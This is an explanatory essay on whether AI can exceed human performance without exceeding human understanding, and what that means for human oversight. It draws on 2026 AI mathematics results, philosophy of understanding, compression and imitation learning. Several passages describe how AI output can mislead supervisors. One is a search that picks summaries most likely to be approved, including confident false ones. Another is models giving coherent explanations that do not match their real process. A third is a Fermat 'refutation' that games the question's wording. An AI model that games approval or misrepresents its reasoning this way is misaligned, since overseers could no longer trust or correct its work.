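# Can AI exceed human performance without exceeding human understanding, and does it matter for oversight?

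## The question and why it bears on oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform people at a growing number of demanding tasks, from chess to research mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether the systems also understand what they are doing, and about whether it matters. It could matter a good deal for oversight, because supervisors who do a task worse than the system need some other advantage to judge its work. A common suggestion is that even if the AI gets more answers right, people understand the subject more deeply and will notice when something is wrong.

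On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. *After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), recounts the argument that followed over how much of the result was the machine's work. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, called the result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which an IBM computer beat the world chess champion.

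People once treated good chess as a measure of intelligence. The art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao recall in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) that this largely stopped when engines began to beat the masters "mindlessly", by mechanically searching through possible sequences of moves. So Buckmaster's remark could mean that machines have overtaken mathematicians, or that solving famous problems takes less understanding than people had assumed.

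Performance is how well a system does on a given set of tasks, regardless of how it does them. Robust competence is the ability to keep succeeding when conditions change in ways the system never practised. Deep Blue performed superbly at chess, but its engineers would have had to modify it if the rules for moving the knight had changed slightly. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but a working definition is a model of how a subject's parts depend on one another that is good enough to predict, explain and handle new cases. A mechanic with such a model of an engine can say what will happen if a hose splits, even if it has never split before. Breadth is the number of subjects a system can handle, and depth is how far its grasp of one subject extends to new and hard cases.

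### Two gaps

The complaint that AI gives "answers without understanding" sometimes means that the AI does not understand the subject in which it performs so well (the AI-side gap), and sometimes that people do not understand something correct the AI has produced (the human-side gap).

Much of what mathematicians objected to in 2026 concerned human understanding. Henry Cohn wrote in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that academic mathematics exists for the sake of understanding, not answers, and he meant mathematicians' understanding. De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and gain insight from. Tao asked in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) what to make of a long proof that a computer has verified but nobody understands, "not even the humans who prompted the tool". He reported that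 by August a website for open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that several submitters had said they were not qualified to vouch for the proofs they submitted.

None of this settles whether the AI understood anything, because an audience can learn as little from a brilliant mathematician who explains badly as from someone who got the right answer by luck. The AI-side gap needs its own test, and Klowden and Tao suggest asking whether a work's author can coherently explain and defend how it came about. In March 2026 they thought this ability still separated people from machines. They also wondered whether people would change the criterion once an AI met it.

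Either gap can occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | People understand what the system produced | People do not understand what the system produced |
|---|---|---|
| **The system understands its subject** (candidates only) | An AI solution to a new research problem that expert referees read and passed | The AI-produced proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| **The system does not understand its subject** | A pocket calculator's product of two long numbers | The computer's case-by-case check in the proof of the four colour theorem |

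Whether anything belongs in the top row is the point in dispute, so its entries are only the best candidates. The refereed solutions come from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose answers have never appeared online. Tao reports that in the second batch, seven of the ten problems drew at least one solution that referees judged essentially flawless or in need of minor revision, in both exposition and correctness. According to McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, the Riemann proof is 17 million lines of computer code that no human has read through. In the bottom row, the four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Its proof relies on a computer to work through an enormous number of cases, and nobody has found a conceptually elegant one, as Tao remarked in March 2026 in *Terence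 Tao*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

A gap in the AI's understanding would reassure a supervisor, since people might see what the system misses, but a gap in human understanding is a worry because people would be signing off on work they cannot follow. Evidence for one gap is not evidence for the other. For example, if nobody can follow an AI's proof, that shows a gap in the readers' understanding and is no reason to conclude that the AI's is shallow.

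### Two grounds for an oversight edge

Oversight means people judging an AI system's work and correcting or stopping the system when it is wrong. An oversight edge is an advantage that lets people judge the work reliably even though the system outperforms them. There are two separate reasons to expect people to keep such an edge. The depth argument is that people understand more deeply than the AI does. The checking argument is that judging an answer is easier than producing it, whoever understands more.

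The checking argument can hold even if no human understands the work in any depth. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs in a large batch of AI mathematics from OpenAI and checked that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". The proofs were written in Lean, a proof checker, which is a program that mechanically confirms that every step of a formal proof follows. Klowden and Tao propose a similar rule, adapted from computer security, where a "blue team" makes new things and a "red team" tests them. Their rule, which applies no matter who understands the subject better, is that it is unsafe to trust AI with blue-team work that the red team, whether people or proof checkers, cannot verify.

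Relying on a proof checker still requires some human understanding. Fermat's last theorem states that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, with the unstated assumption that the natural numbers start at 1. An AI that started at 0 could "refute" the theorem with 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and a proof checker would certify the refutation. Klowden and Tao use this example to show that somebody still has to know what question was meant, though that takes much less depth than finding the proof.

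The depth argument could hold in a field where checking is no easier than producing. Copernicus's Sun-centred theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been patching for more than a thousand years. The Sun-centred theory pulled ahead only with Kepler's ellipses, as Tao told Patel. Anyone who judged the two theories by their predictions at the time would have rejected the better one. If people kept an edge over an AI in such a field, it would be because they had the depth to sense which theory deserved patience.

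Evidence that an AI understands its subject deeply would weaken only the depth argument, while evidence that its work is hard to check would weaken only the checking argument.

### The case for human depth

In the same interview Tao said of AI systems, "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth, human experts at least." He compared them to jumping machines in a dark mountain range. They can jump two metres, higher than any person, so they clear the low walls, but they can't grab a handhold partway up, stay there, pull others up and jump again. By then AI had helped solve about fifty of the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems, but almost all of those had received very little earlier work. In systematic sweeps, the success rate on any given problem was perhaps 1% or 2%. Solving a problem also didn't improve a system, because each new session started with no memory of the last.

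Tao drew from this a plan for dividing up research, in which AI maps whole fields and makes the easy observations while experts take on the islands of difficulty. This plan does not go as far as the depth argument. A conclusion about oversight needs a further premise, that people who can solve deeper problems than the AI are also able to find the errors in its solutions.

AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), from November, reports a general feeling among mathematicians that AI reasoning went through a "phase transition" in the preceding eight or nine months. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other holders of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that language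 models can now solve major open problems in many fields. Yates (2026) wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Progress elsewhere is more uneven. Tao's October lecture slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), contrast these results with inadequate performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data.

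Tao's claim about depth was partly a claim about which problems AI could solve, and that part now looks wrong. Solving a hard problem may not prove a deep understanding of it, but anyone who defends the claim this way needs evidence of shallow understanding other than AI's failure to solve certain problems.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. The essay's title, *Jagged Intelligence*, is a recent term for this unevenness. A system that beats people at advanced mathematics may get a primary-school problem wrong, or answer a question correctly in one wording but not in another that any person would treat as the same. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's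 number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. In 2025, every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details of this kind. Mitchell also describes a neural network from 2018 that classified skin lesions with high accuracy, partly by detecting rulers, which doctors often included in photographs of malignant lesions.

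These cases show performance without robust competence and, in the ruler case, without much that anyone would call understanding. They are old by the field's standards and cannot show how the systems of December 2026 behave, though in October Tao still called AI performance "extremely jagged". Mitchell's conclusion is also weaker than the depth argument needs. She holds that whatever internal models of the world these systems have "are not like ours", but they could differ from ours without being shallower. Strange failures also make supervision harder, because a supervisor can guess where a tired colleague will slip but has much less idea where a machine will.

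Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has defended the opposing view, that good enough prediction requires understanding. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and he argues that to do this really well, a network has to learn a "world model", an internal representation of the people and things the text is about. Mitchell quotes both this argument and Sutskever's 2025 statement that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The two are compatible, because a system could have some understanding but less than its test scores suggest.

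### What "superhuman" means

Calling AI superhuman doesn't specify which humans it outperforms. They could be the average person, the best expert, or a team of experts with time to work. A program that reads chest X-rays more accurately than three in four radiologists is far better than the average person but still worse than the best radiologist. Chess is a clear case, because no grandmaster has been a match for the engines for decades. Mathematics is less clear. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports a prediction by Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, that AI will become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at producing conjectures and insightful definitions. Outdoing any one mathematician at that is much easier than outdoing the profession, which pools the work of thousands over decades.

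Many copies of an AI system can also work at once. Even a system with a success rate of 1% or 2% can look impressive if someone runs it on every problem and publishes only the successes.

Supervision, too, is often a team effort. A panel of reviewers with a month will catch problems that a single expert with ten minutes would miss, so the panel may still be able to supervise an AI that outperforms the hurried expert.

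Once an AI surpasses the best humans, though, even a panel may be unable to measure its performance. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines researchers in 1970 who ask grandmasters to grade a chess computer's moves. The method would have worked for decades but begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters favour are not always the ones that win. Chess engines can still be tested against one another, but medicine has no equivalent contest. Suppose an AI marks a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. A test that takes the radiologists' verdict as the truth will count this as a mistake, and the score will be corrected only if somebody checks the patient's outcome a year later.

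## What understanding is, and whether anything could have more of it than people

A person can know that it is raining without understanding rain, which involves seeing how moisture, temperature and clouds depend on one another. Philosophers broadly accept this distinction but disagree about what it means to see such connections, and the answer affects whether a machine could do it.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into those that define it by what a system can do and those that define it by what the system has inside. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Two scientists could agree on these facts and still disagree about which program understands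 falling objects better.

### The main accounts

For the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, people understand a subject when they grasp the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information about it. Grasping is a metaphor, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, philosophers rarely explain what it means. Stephen Grimm gives a more definite account than most. He describes a map of dependencies whose parts can take different values, with arrows showing what affects what. Someone with such a map of an engine can change "thermostat working" to "thermostat stuck" and follow the arrows to the rising temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Grimm thinks of these maps as "mobile", and a mind that uses them has to be able to follow their changes. A machine could have such a map too,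 but it would also have to use the map to produce its answers.

It may also matter how someone acquired the map. Kvanvig imagines a reader of a history book full of errors whose dyslexia, by a one-in-a-billion chance, turns them all into truths. He thinks this reader could understand the history. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, had already argued that understanding can't come from this kind of luck, because it is a kind of knowledge, and a belief that is true by sheer luck is not knowledge. A language model learns mostly from text of mixed quality, so it would qualify more easily on Kvanvig's view than on Grimm's, which would require evidence that its training reliably produces accurate connections.

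Other philosophers put explanation at the centre. Michael Strevens holds that understanding requires explanation, and Kareem Khalifa thinks that understanding something amounts to knowing a correct explanation of it. But someone can know a correct explanation without knowing much. In Bradford Skow's example, a person knows that a strip of litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, but has no idea how acid turns paper red. Khalifa's view also raises the awkward question of whether AI systems have beliefs, since philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief. Chen and colleagues suggest that other internal representations with similar content could serve in place of beliefs.

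Henk de Regt also ties understanding to explanation, but he considers the feeling of understanding neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding something. So a machine would not need an "aha!" experience to understand, and people who have one may be mistaken. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't. A supervisor's feeling that they understand a subject more deeply than an AI is therefore weak evidence that they do.

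A good explanation from an AI is not conclusive either. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models work on two kinds of technical problem: tuning how a compiler turns programs into machine code, and choosing the settings for training a neural network. He compared how often the models' actions worked with how often their explanations matched the real cause. On the problem where measurements revealed little about causes, the actions worked 31 percentage points more often than the explanations were right. On the other, where measurements revealed more, the explanations had a 30-point lead, so the models could diagnose a fault correctly and still fail to fix it. The study covered only two kinds of problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the 61-point swing between them runs from 33 to 91. But the explanations were coherent in both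 cases, so a supervisor could not have told from reading them which kind of failure was happening.

Alison Hills defines understanding why something is so by six abilities. Suppose an engine overheated because its thermostat stuck. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer the overheating from the stuck thermostat and identify the thermostat as the cause of the overheating. They can also reason in both directions about a similar case, such as an engine with a leaking radiator. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees. Sullivan replies in *Understanding* that they are the same cognitive abilities people use in ordinary knowledge, not a special kind of know-how.

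Whoever is right about that, Hills's account is the easiest to apply to a chatbot, because a supervisor can test for all six abilities in conversation. Klowden and Tao similarly suggest that an author should be able to explain and defend a work. The ability to handle similar cases is the difficult one to test, because a system trained on most of what people have written about engines may have encountered the leaking radiator before and could answer correctly from memory.

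The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed up another approach as "comprehension is compression". Wilkenfeld turns this into a definition in *Understanding as Compression*. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. Forgetting even a trivial step in the middle would have left the student lost, whereas a logician remembers the main points and can work out the rest.

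Wilkenfeld's definition treats understanding as a matter of degree, and nothing in it obviously prevents a machine from having more than a person, although he states it only for persons. A computer could shorten a proof by spotting repeated strings of symbols, but he doubts that this kind of compression would usually count as understanding. Even for people, the shortest description is not always the most enlightening. In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom, written with a single logical symbol, can replace the usual basic rules for "and", "or" and "not", but hardly anyone would want to reason with it.

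Robert Brandom and Philipp Koralus leave the inner part out of their accounts of understanding. Brandom says that a student of mathematics should practise the moves until he has mastered them, rather than wait for some "inner light" to go on. Koralus thinks competence is the part of the notion of understanding worth caring about. On this view, a machine that is competent enough understands, and nobody needs to look inside it to find out. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) say in *Why We Care About Understanding* that this view discards a distinction people need.

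### Why people look for understanding

Their argument starts from a practical problem. People often have to decide whether to rely on a pilot or a doctor, but they can't directly observe the robust competence they want from either. A track record takes effort to assemble, mostly covers routine conditions, and may belong to someone who will fail when conditions change.

So people check for understanding instead. They ask a doctor why she chose a treatment, or what she would change if the patient were pregnant, and in a few minutes they can learn something that years of records might not reveal. Queloz and Beckmann suggest, in what they call the proxy hypothesis, that the concept of understanding developed as an efficient stand-in for robust competence, and that people use it to decide whom to trust and learn from.

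Performance is an imperfect proxy for understanding. Achilles may be robustly competent in battle, but he owes this mostly to strength, speed and reflexes, and only a little to any theory of combat. Clear explanations and right answers to what-if questions are good signs of understanding because they are hard to produce consistently without a good mental model, "at least for human agents", as Queloz and Beckmann add. Such signs may be less reliable in an AI. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify, but Chen and colleagues point out that the exam may not measure the same ability in a language model as it does in a law graduate.

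Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that a system understands a domain if it has a mental model that captures how the domain's parts are related and makes the domain easier to predict and to describe briefly. This definition isn't restricted to people or brains. It also covers a chess grandmaster's feel for a position, because the grandmaster can have a model without being able to put it into words.

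### What a model costs

The even numbers from 2 to 2,000 show how prediction and brevity go together. A plain table of these 1,000 numbers takes 11,000 binary digits, or bits, at 11 bits per number. The phrase "even numbers from 2 to 2000" takes 216 bits, at eight bits for each of its 27 characters. Someone who has the rule can also continue the list to 2,002, but the table alone gives no basis for predicting the next number.

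Queloz and Beckmann describe the forming of a mental model as a search for the model that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

D is the data, in the example the list of numbers. M is a model of the data, such as the rule or the table. L(M) is the length of the model in bits. L(D|M), "the length of D given M", is the number of further bits needed to recover the data once the model is known. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a bit of the model counts compared with one of those further bits.

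For the rule, L(M) is 216 bits and L(D|M) is zero, because the rule gives every number in the list. If three numbers in the list were misprints, the rule would need three exceptions, each taking 10 bits for the position and 11 for the wrong number, and L(D|M) would rise to 63. With λ at 1, the total would be 279 bits, still a small fraction of the table's 11,000.

Most models give probabilities, not certainties. An outcome to which the model gave probability P then takes −log₂ P bits to encode, which is zero bits if P is 1, one bit if P is 1/2, and ten bits if P is 1/1,024. L(D|M) is the sum of these lengths, so it measures how surprising the data are under the model, and predicting better means making L(D|M) smaller.

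A learner's goal is to predict future data, but it has only past data to learn from. The table captures the past data as completely as the rule does, so L(D|M) is zero for both. The rule does better only on the other term, λL(M). The weight on simplicity therefore helps steer a learner away from memorising and towards patterns that will continue.

At λ = 1, the sum is the one used in the minimum description length principle, a standard tool of statistics. The right value of λ depends on the purpose. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may have reason to set it high, while an ethnographer studying one culture's peculiarities may have reason to set it lower.

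### Accurate but illegible

People have several reasons to keep their models short. A model has to fit into memory and be simple enough to think with. People who want others to trust them have to show what they understand, often in a short conversation, and teachers have to pass their understanding on to students. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the last two pressures, both social, explain why people strive for anything as compact as Kepler's three laws of planetary motion, since memory alone would allow much messier models.

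Models can be simple or complicated, and they can predict well or badly, which gives four forms of understanding. Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions, which Kepler worked from, is *nascent* because it was bulky and had little predictive power. Newton's laws are *elegant* because they are simple and highly predictive. A historian's account of why a war broke out is *schematic*, which means it is simple enough to tell but predicts little. Large climate models and many deep learning systems are *opaque*. They predict very well but are far too complicated for anyone to display or teach.

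A made-up comparison shows how a system ends up opaque. Suppose one weather model takes 200 bits to write down and leaves 1,000 bits of data unpredicted, while another takes 5,000 bits and leaves only 100. At λ = 1, the short model has the lower total, 1,200 against 5,100. At λ = 0.1, the long model has the lower total, 600 against 1,020. As λ approaches zero, even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies any amount of added complexity.

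Training a network only to predict the next word comes close to this. Engineers often penalise complexity, but mainly to stop the network from fitting chance patterns in past data, and a network can avoid that and still be unreadable. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, but this doesn't supply the missing social pressure, because people don't rate the process that produces the answers. A system can learn to write explanations that people like while the process behind its predictions stays as complicated as before, which would fit Chacón Sartori's results.

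Opaque understanding still counts as understanding on this account, so the difficulty of reading such a model is a human-side gap.

### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever uses the same link between prediction and compression to argue that language models understand. He describes written language as a "projection of the world onto text", and concludes that "predicting the next token well means you understand the underlying reality" (a token is a word or part of a word). His example is a detective story that is about to name the culprit. Knowing that the butler is often guilty will not help a system much in predicting the name, because each story has its own facts, lies and motives.

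Queloz and Beckmann accept that prediction requires sensitivity to some structure, but they ask which structure. A stenographer could shorten Brahe's catalogue considerably by abbreviating recurring words. The shorthand would capture patterns in the notation but not in the sky, so it could not predict where Venus will be next week. A language model might likewise pick up shallow patterns in its text, the grammar of English, or the relations among the things the text is about. We cannot tell which of these it has found from low average surprise alone.

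The detective story also shows that the pressure towards deep understanding can be weak. If there are eight suspects and a system has no idea who did it, the culprit's name adds three bits to its prediction loss, while the rest of the novel adds many thousands. A system could get very good at predicting novels while still being very bad at working out who did it, and further training would reward it only slightly for improving. That small reward does add up over a great many stories. Sutskever's argument gives a good reason to expect some understanding in a system that predicts text extremely well, but it doesn't show how much understanding any particular system has, or in which subjects.

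### Whether performance and understanding can come apart

If Brandom and Koralus are right, robust competence and understanding are the same thing, so an AI that outperformed people at a subject under all sorts of conditions would understand it better than they do. An AI could still score better on one exam than its understanding warranted, because passing one exam is not robust competence. But to show that it lacked understanding, someone would have to find conditions under which it failed.

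If understanding is an inner organization, as Grimm, Wilkenfeld, and Queloz and Beckmann hold, there can be a gap between performance and understanding. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, as the table and the rule do for any even number up to 2,000.

The gap between performance and understanding becomes harder to sustain as the range of tasks widens. For the even numbers up to 2,000,000, a table takes 21 million bits, while the rule grows from 216 bits to 240. If the tasks also include odd numbers and squares, each needs another table. Similarly, in science, Kepler's laws describe planetary motion compactly but do not cover tides or falling objects, while Newton's laws cover all three. A system with limited memory that succeeds across a wide and changing range of tasks must be using structure that the tasks share.

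This makes it implausible that a very capable general system would understand nothing, but its understanding could still fall short of its performance. Today's systems have a lot of memory, and they could combine thousands of narrow regularities where a physicist would use one law. Like Achilles, they may also owe some of their success to speed.

It also doesn't settle who understands more. Queloz and Beckmann grade depth of understanding by a combination of how compressed a model is, how accurate it is, and how wide a range of data it covers. An opaque AI's model might be more accurate and cover a wider range than any human expert's, but be less compressed. The depth argument concerns how well a model handles new and hard cases, which depends more on accuracy and range than on compression. A compact model has other advantages for a supervisor, because people can state it, challenge it and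 teach it to a colleague, but they can do all of that with a compact model that is wrong.

### Whether human understanding has a ceiling

None of these accounts puts people at the top of the scale. Khalifa describes a spectrum that runs from minimal understanding through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds a formal logic on this spectrum, in which ideal understanding means meeting every standard in an endless series, each stricter than the last. Nobody comes near that, so it is possible to understand more than the best human scientists do. Wei also compares understanding one question at a time, so one agent can have a better understanding than another of why the Earth orbits the Sun but a worse understanding of why a particular war broke out.

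The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, argues that nothing could permanently exceed human understanding. He thinks people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anything else can. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, he reasons that the brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Its only limits are therefore speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

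The opposing idea is cognitive closure. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind closed to something if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Noam Chomsky's example is a rat, which can learn complicated mazes but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. More practice won't help, because rats have no concept of a prime. Human minds are also products of biology, and Chomsky sees no reason why they should be free of blind spots. McGinn suggests that one human blind spot is how the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people can observe experiences only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and have no faculty that reveals the link between them.

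Deutsch told Patel that saying a question is beyond human reach, without giving a reason, is a bad explanation, because anyone could say the same of any unsolved question. This objection works against an argument that rests only on a comparison with rats. McGinn does give a reason, but not a strong one, because physicists have formed many concepts, such as the quantum field, that neither introspection nor the senses supply directly.

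Deutsch also argues that if some concepts need special brain hardware that people lack, an artificial device could do the same job. Such hardware would work by sending signals to the rest of the brain, he says, and a device could compute the same signals. A person who was unable to understand a concept could therefore, in principle, have that blind spot repaired. If people have blind spots that no addition could repair, an AI built differently might not share them, and could understand things that no human ever will.

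Even without blind spots, finite memory and time may limit what people can understand. Nobody can live for a thousand years or hold a million interacting parts in mind. McBurnett reported that the AI-produced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Reading it for eight hours a day, at ten seconds a line, would take a person about sixteen years, and they would have confirmed each step without necessarily seeing why the whole proof works.

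In terms of the formula, a person can't take in a model whose length L(M) exceeds some limit. If the shortest adequate model of a subject is over that limit, a person can still work through it step by step with pencil and paper, as a computer would, but without understanding it. A subject may have a much shorter model that nobody has found yet, as the motion of the planets did before Kepler, but there is no guarantee of one. A random string of digits has no description shorter than itself, and nobody knows how much of the world has more structure than that but still no model short enough for a person to understand.

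When Patel asked whether a finite amount of matter would limit what people can achieve, Deutsch replied that people would still decide what to fill the available memory with. That is true, but choosing what to store doesn't help if a single explanation is larger than the whole memory.

His better reply is that people can add more. To some extent they always have, by writing things down and dividing subjects among specialists. Chen and colleagues accept that a group of people and tools may understand something that no single member does. Adding memory to an individual brain would raise the limit on what that person could understand, if the new memory worked as part of their thinking. Nobody can yet do this on anything like the scale required. Someone who instead has a separate machine do the thinking and report the result is in the same position as a person supervising an AI.

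Deutsch also uses "can" broadly, so that people can understand many things they never will. Patel pointed out to him that between 21% and 24% of American adults fall into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which seems to put quantum computing out of their reach. Deutsch answered that nothing in their brains prevents them from learning it, but they would first need to acquire a lot of background and have a reason to go through with it. A friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work.

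Even if Deutsch is right, he has ruled out only a permanent difference in kind between minds. One mind may still understand far more than another at any given time. His argument also doesn't favour people over machines, since he expects an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with the full range of human thought, to be a universal explainer too. He did not think the AI of the time qualified, and said that no such system could have thought of the smartphone.

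Supervisors have to work with the understanding that people have now. Mathematicians may one day find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a person can understand, but someone who has to approve an AI's work by Friday can use only the explanations available by then.

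## How a system can outperform people without understanding more than they do

Developers first train language models to predict what people write, but a model that imitates people can still outperform them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways this can happen, some of which require no more understanding than the people already had. Systems can also outperform people without imitating anyone, for instance by searching through more options than a person could consider.

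### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose 25 people independently guess the weight of a parcel. Their guesses are typically off by 10 grams, some too high and some too low. Averaging n independent guesses divides the typical error by √n, so the average of these 25 is typically off by 10/5, or 2 grams. Perhaps nobody in the group can guess that accurately, but calculating the average required no knowledge of parcels.

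Averaging does not remove errors that people share. If all 25 people tend to guess 5 grams too heavy, their average will tend to be 5 grams too heavy as well, and adding more people with the same bias will not correct it.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model that predicts people's behaviour can take this kind of average without anyone telling it to. The paper's models learned chess by predicting the next move in records of human games. Such a model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, it picks each move about as often as the players did, and close to zero it nearly always picks the most probable one.

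Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, while 30% make one blunder and 30% another. A model trained to imitate them plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature T usually means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Lowering T to 0.1 in effect takes a vote among the players, and the model then plays the best move about 90% of the time.

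Zhang and colleagues proved that, without the vote, a perfect imitator can't beat the best player it learned from if all the players face the same positions, because its average result is the average of theirs. To test the effect of lowering the temperature, they trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players rated up to 1300 and a third on players rated up to 1500. The models saw only the moves and the results, never the rules. With the temperature near zero, the first two models reached a rating of around 1500, but the third did no better than the best players it learned from.

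The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one involves more than random mistakes. The gains also came largely from a few critical positions, where a vote avoids a blunder. Zhang and colleagues say this effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

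Combining many people's knowledge can produce large gains when their errors are independent. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained a small language model on the writings of simulated experts about a fictional world. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on the writings of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were scattered at random, so the correct answer was usually more common than any single wrong one.

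### Pooling what people know

Real mistakes are seldom so conveniently scattered, but people tend to write about subjects they know. Cunningham points out that a model will therefore answer questions about insects like an entomologist and questions about water like a hydrologist. But it may also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

Abreu and colleagues put this as a formula. For a model trained on two experts, a and b, to do better than both by picking the right specialist, it must be true that

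E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers a question, g is that expert's share of the writing on the question, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, people who know more about a subject have to write more about it.

A model can also combine facts that no one person has put together. Suppose a greenhouse produces 8 kilograms of tomatoes a week with both fertiliser and heating. One gardener has found that it produces 6 without fertiliser, and another that it produces 5 without heating. Neither has tried removing both. A system that has read both gardeners' notes can subtract the two losses, 2 and 3, from the original 8 and predict 3 kilograms.

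Cunningham calls this mechanism interpolation, and a system can use it to answer a question that nobody could answer alone. The two gardeners could have worked out the same sum by talking to each other, but nobody can talk to every author in a scientific literature. The sum is also right only if the two effects add up. If fertiliser does nothing in the cold, the right answer is 5. So pooling facts well can require some understanding of how they fit together.

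Cunningham distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance. A system can beat the average person, the best person overall, or, hardest of all, the best person on each question. Averaging and specialization are enough for the first two. For the third, a system that imitates people has to combine facts, draw on knowledge people can't put into words, or notice patterns people have missed.

Even a model trained to imitate people can go beyond their understanding by learning patterns they have missed. Suppose a model is trained on astronomers' writings, including their raw observations, before anyone has noticed some cycle in the movements of Venus. If someone asks the model where Venus will be on June 16, it will give the astronomers' wrong answer. But if someone gives it the start of a log entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may complete the entry correctly. Cunningham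 knew of no clear case of a language model doing this. He cites research since the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues, though nobody would say those formulas understood medicine.

### Searching a learned judgment

People can often recognise something good that they could not have made. Cunningham treats this as tacit knowledge, which people use in their judgments but can't state. A computer can exploit this knowledge if people rate many examples, a model learns to predict the ratings, and a program then searches for whatever has the highest predicted rating. If a slogan can vary in 20 yes-or-no ways, a program can rate all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, versions, which is more than people would rate themselves.

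Cunningham describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model in this way to summarise texts, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted, so the comparison may overstate the model's advantage.

A program can search a million candidate summaries for the one its supervisor is most likely to approve. This method produces better summaries than people can write, but the improvement is limited by what people can judge. If readers mistake confidence for accuracy, the search will favour confident summaries, including false ones. The supervisor will have trouble catching these because the program has already selected them for their likelihood of being approved.

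### Looking ahead

Chess programs also search, but through future moves. If each player has about 30 legal moves in a position, looking two moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. The program scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best move. Even if it scores positions just by counting the pieces, it will find every way to lose a queen within those four moves, while a person who understands the game far better can still overlook one.

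DeepMind measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program for the board game Go. The program's neural network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead, slightly below the version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the rating rose to 5,185. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. Search added 2,130 points without changing the network or whatever it understood about Go.

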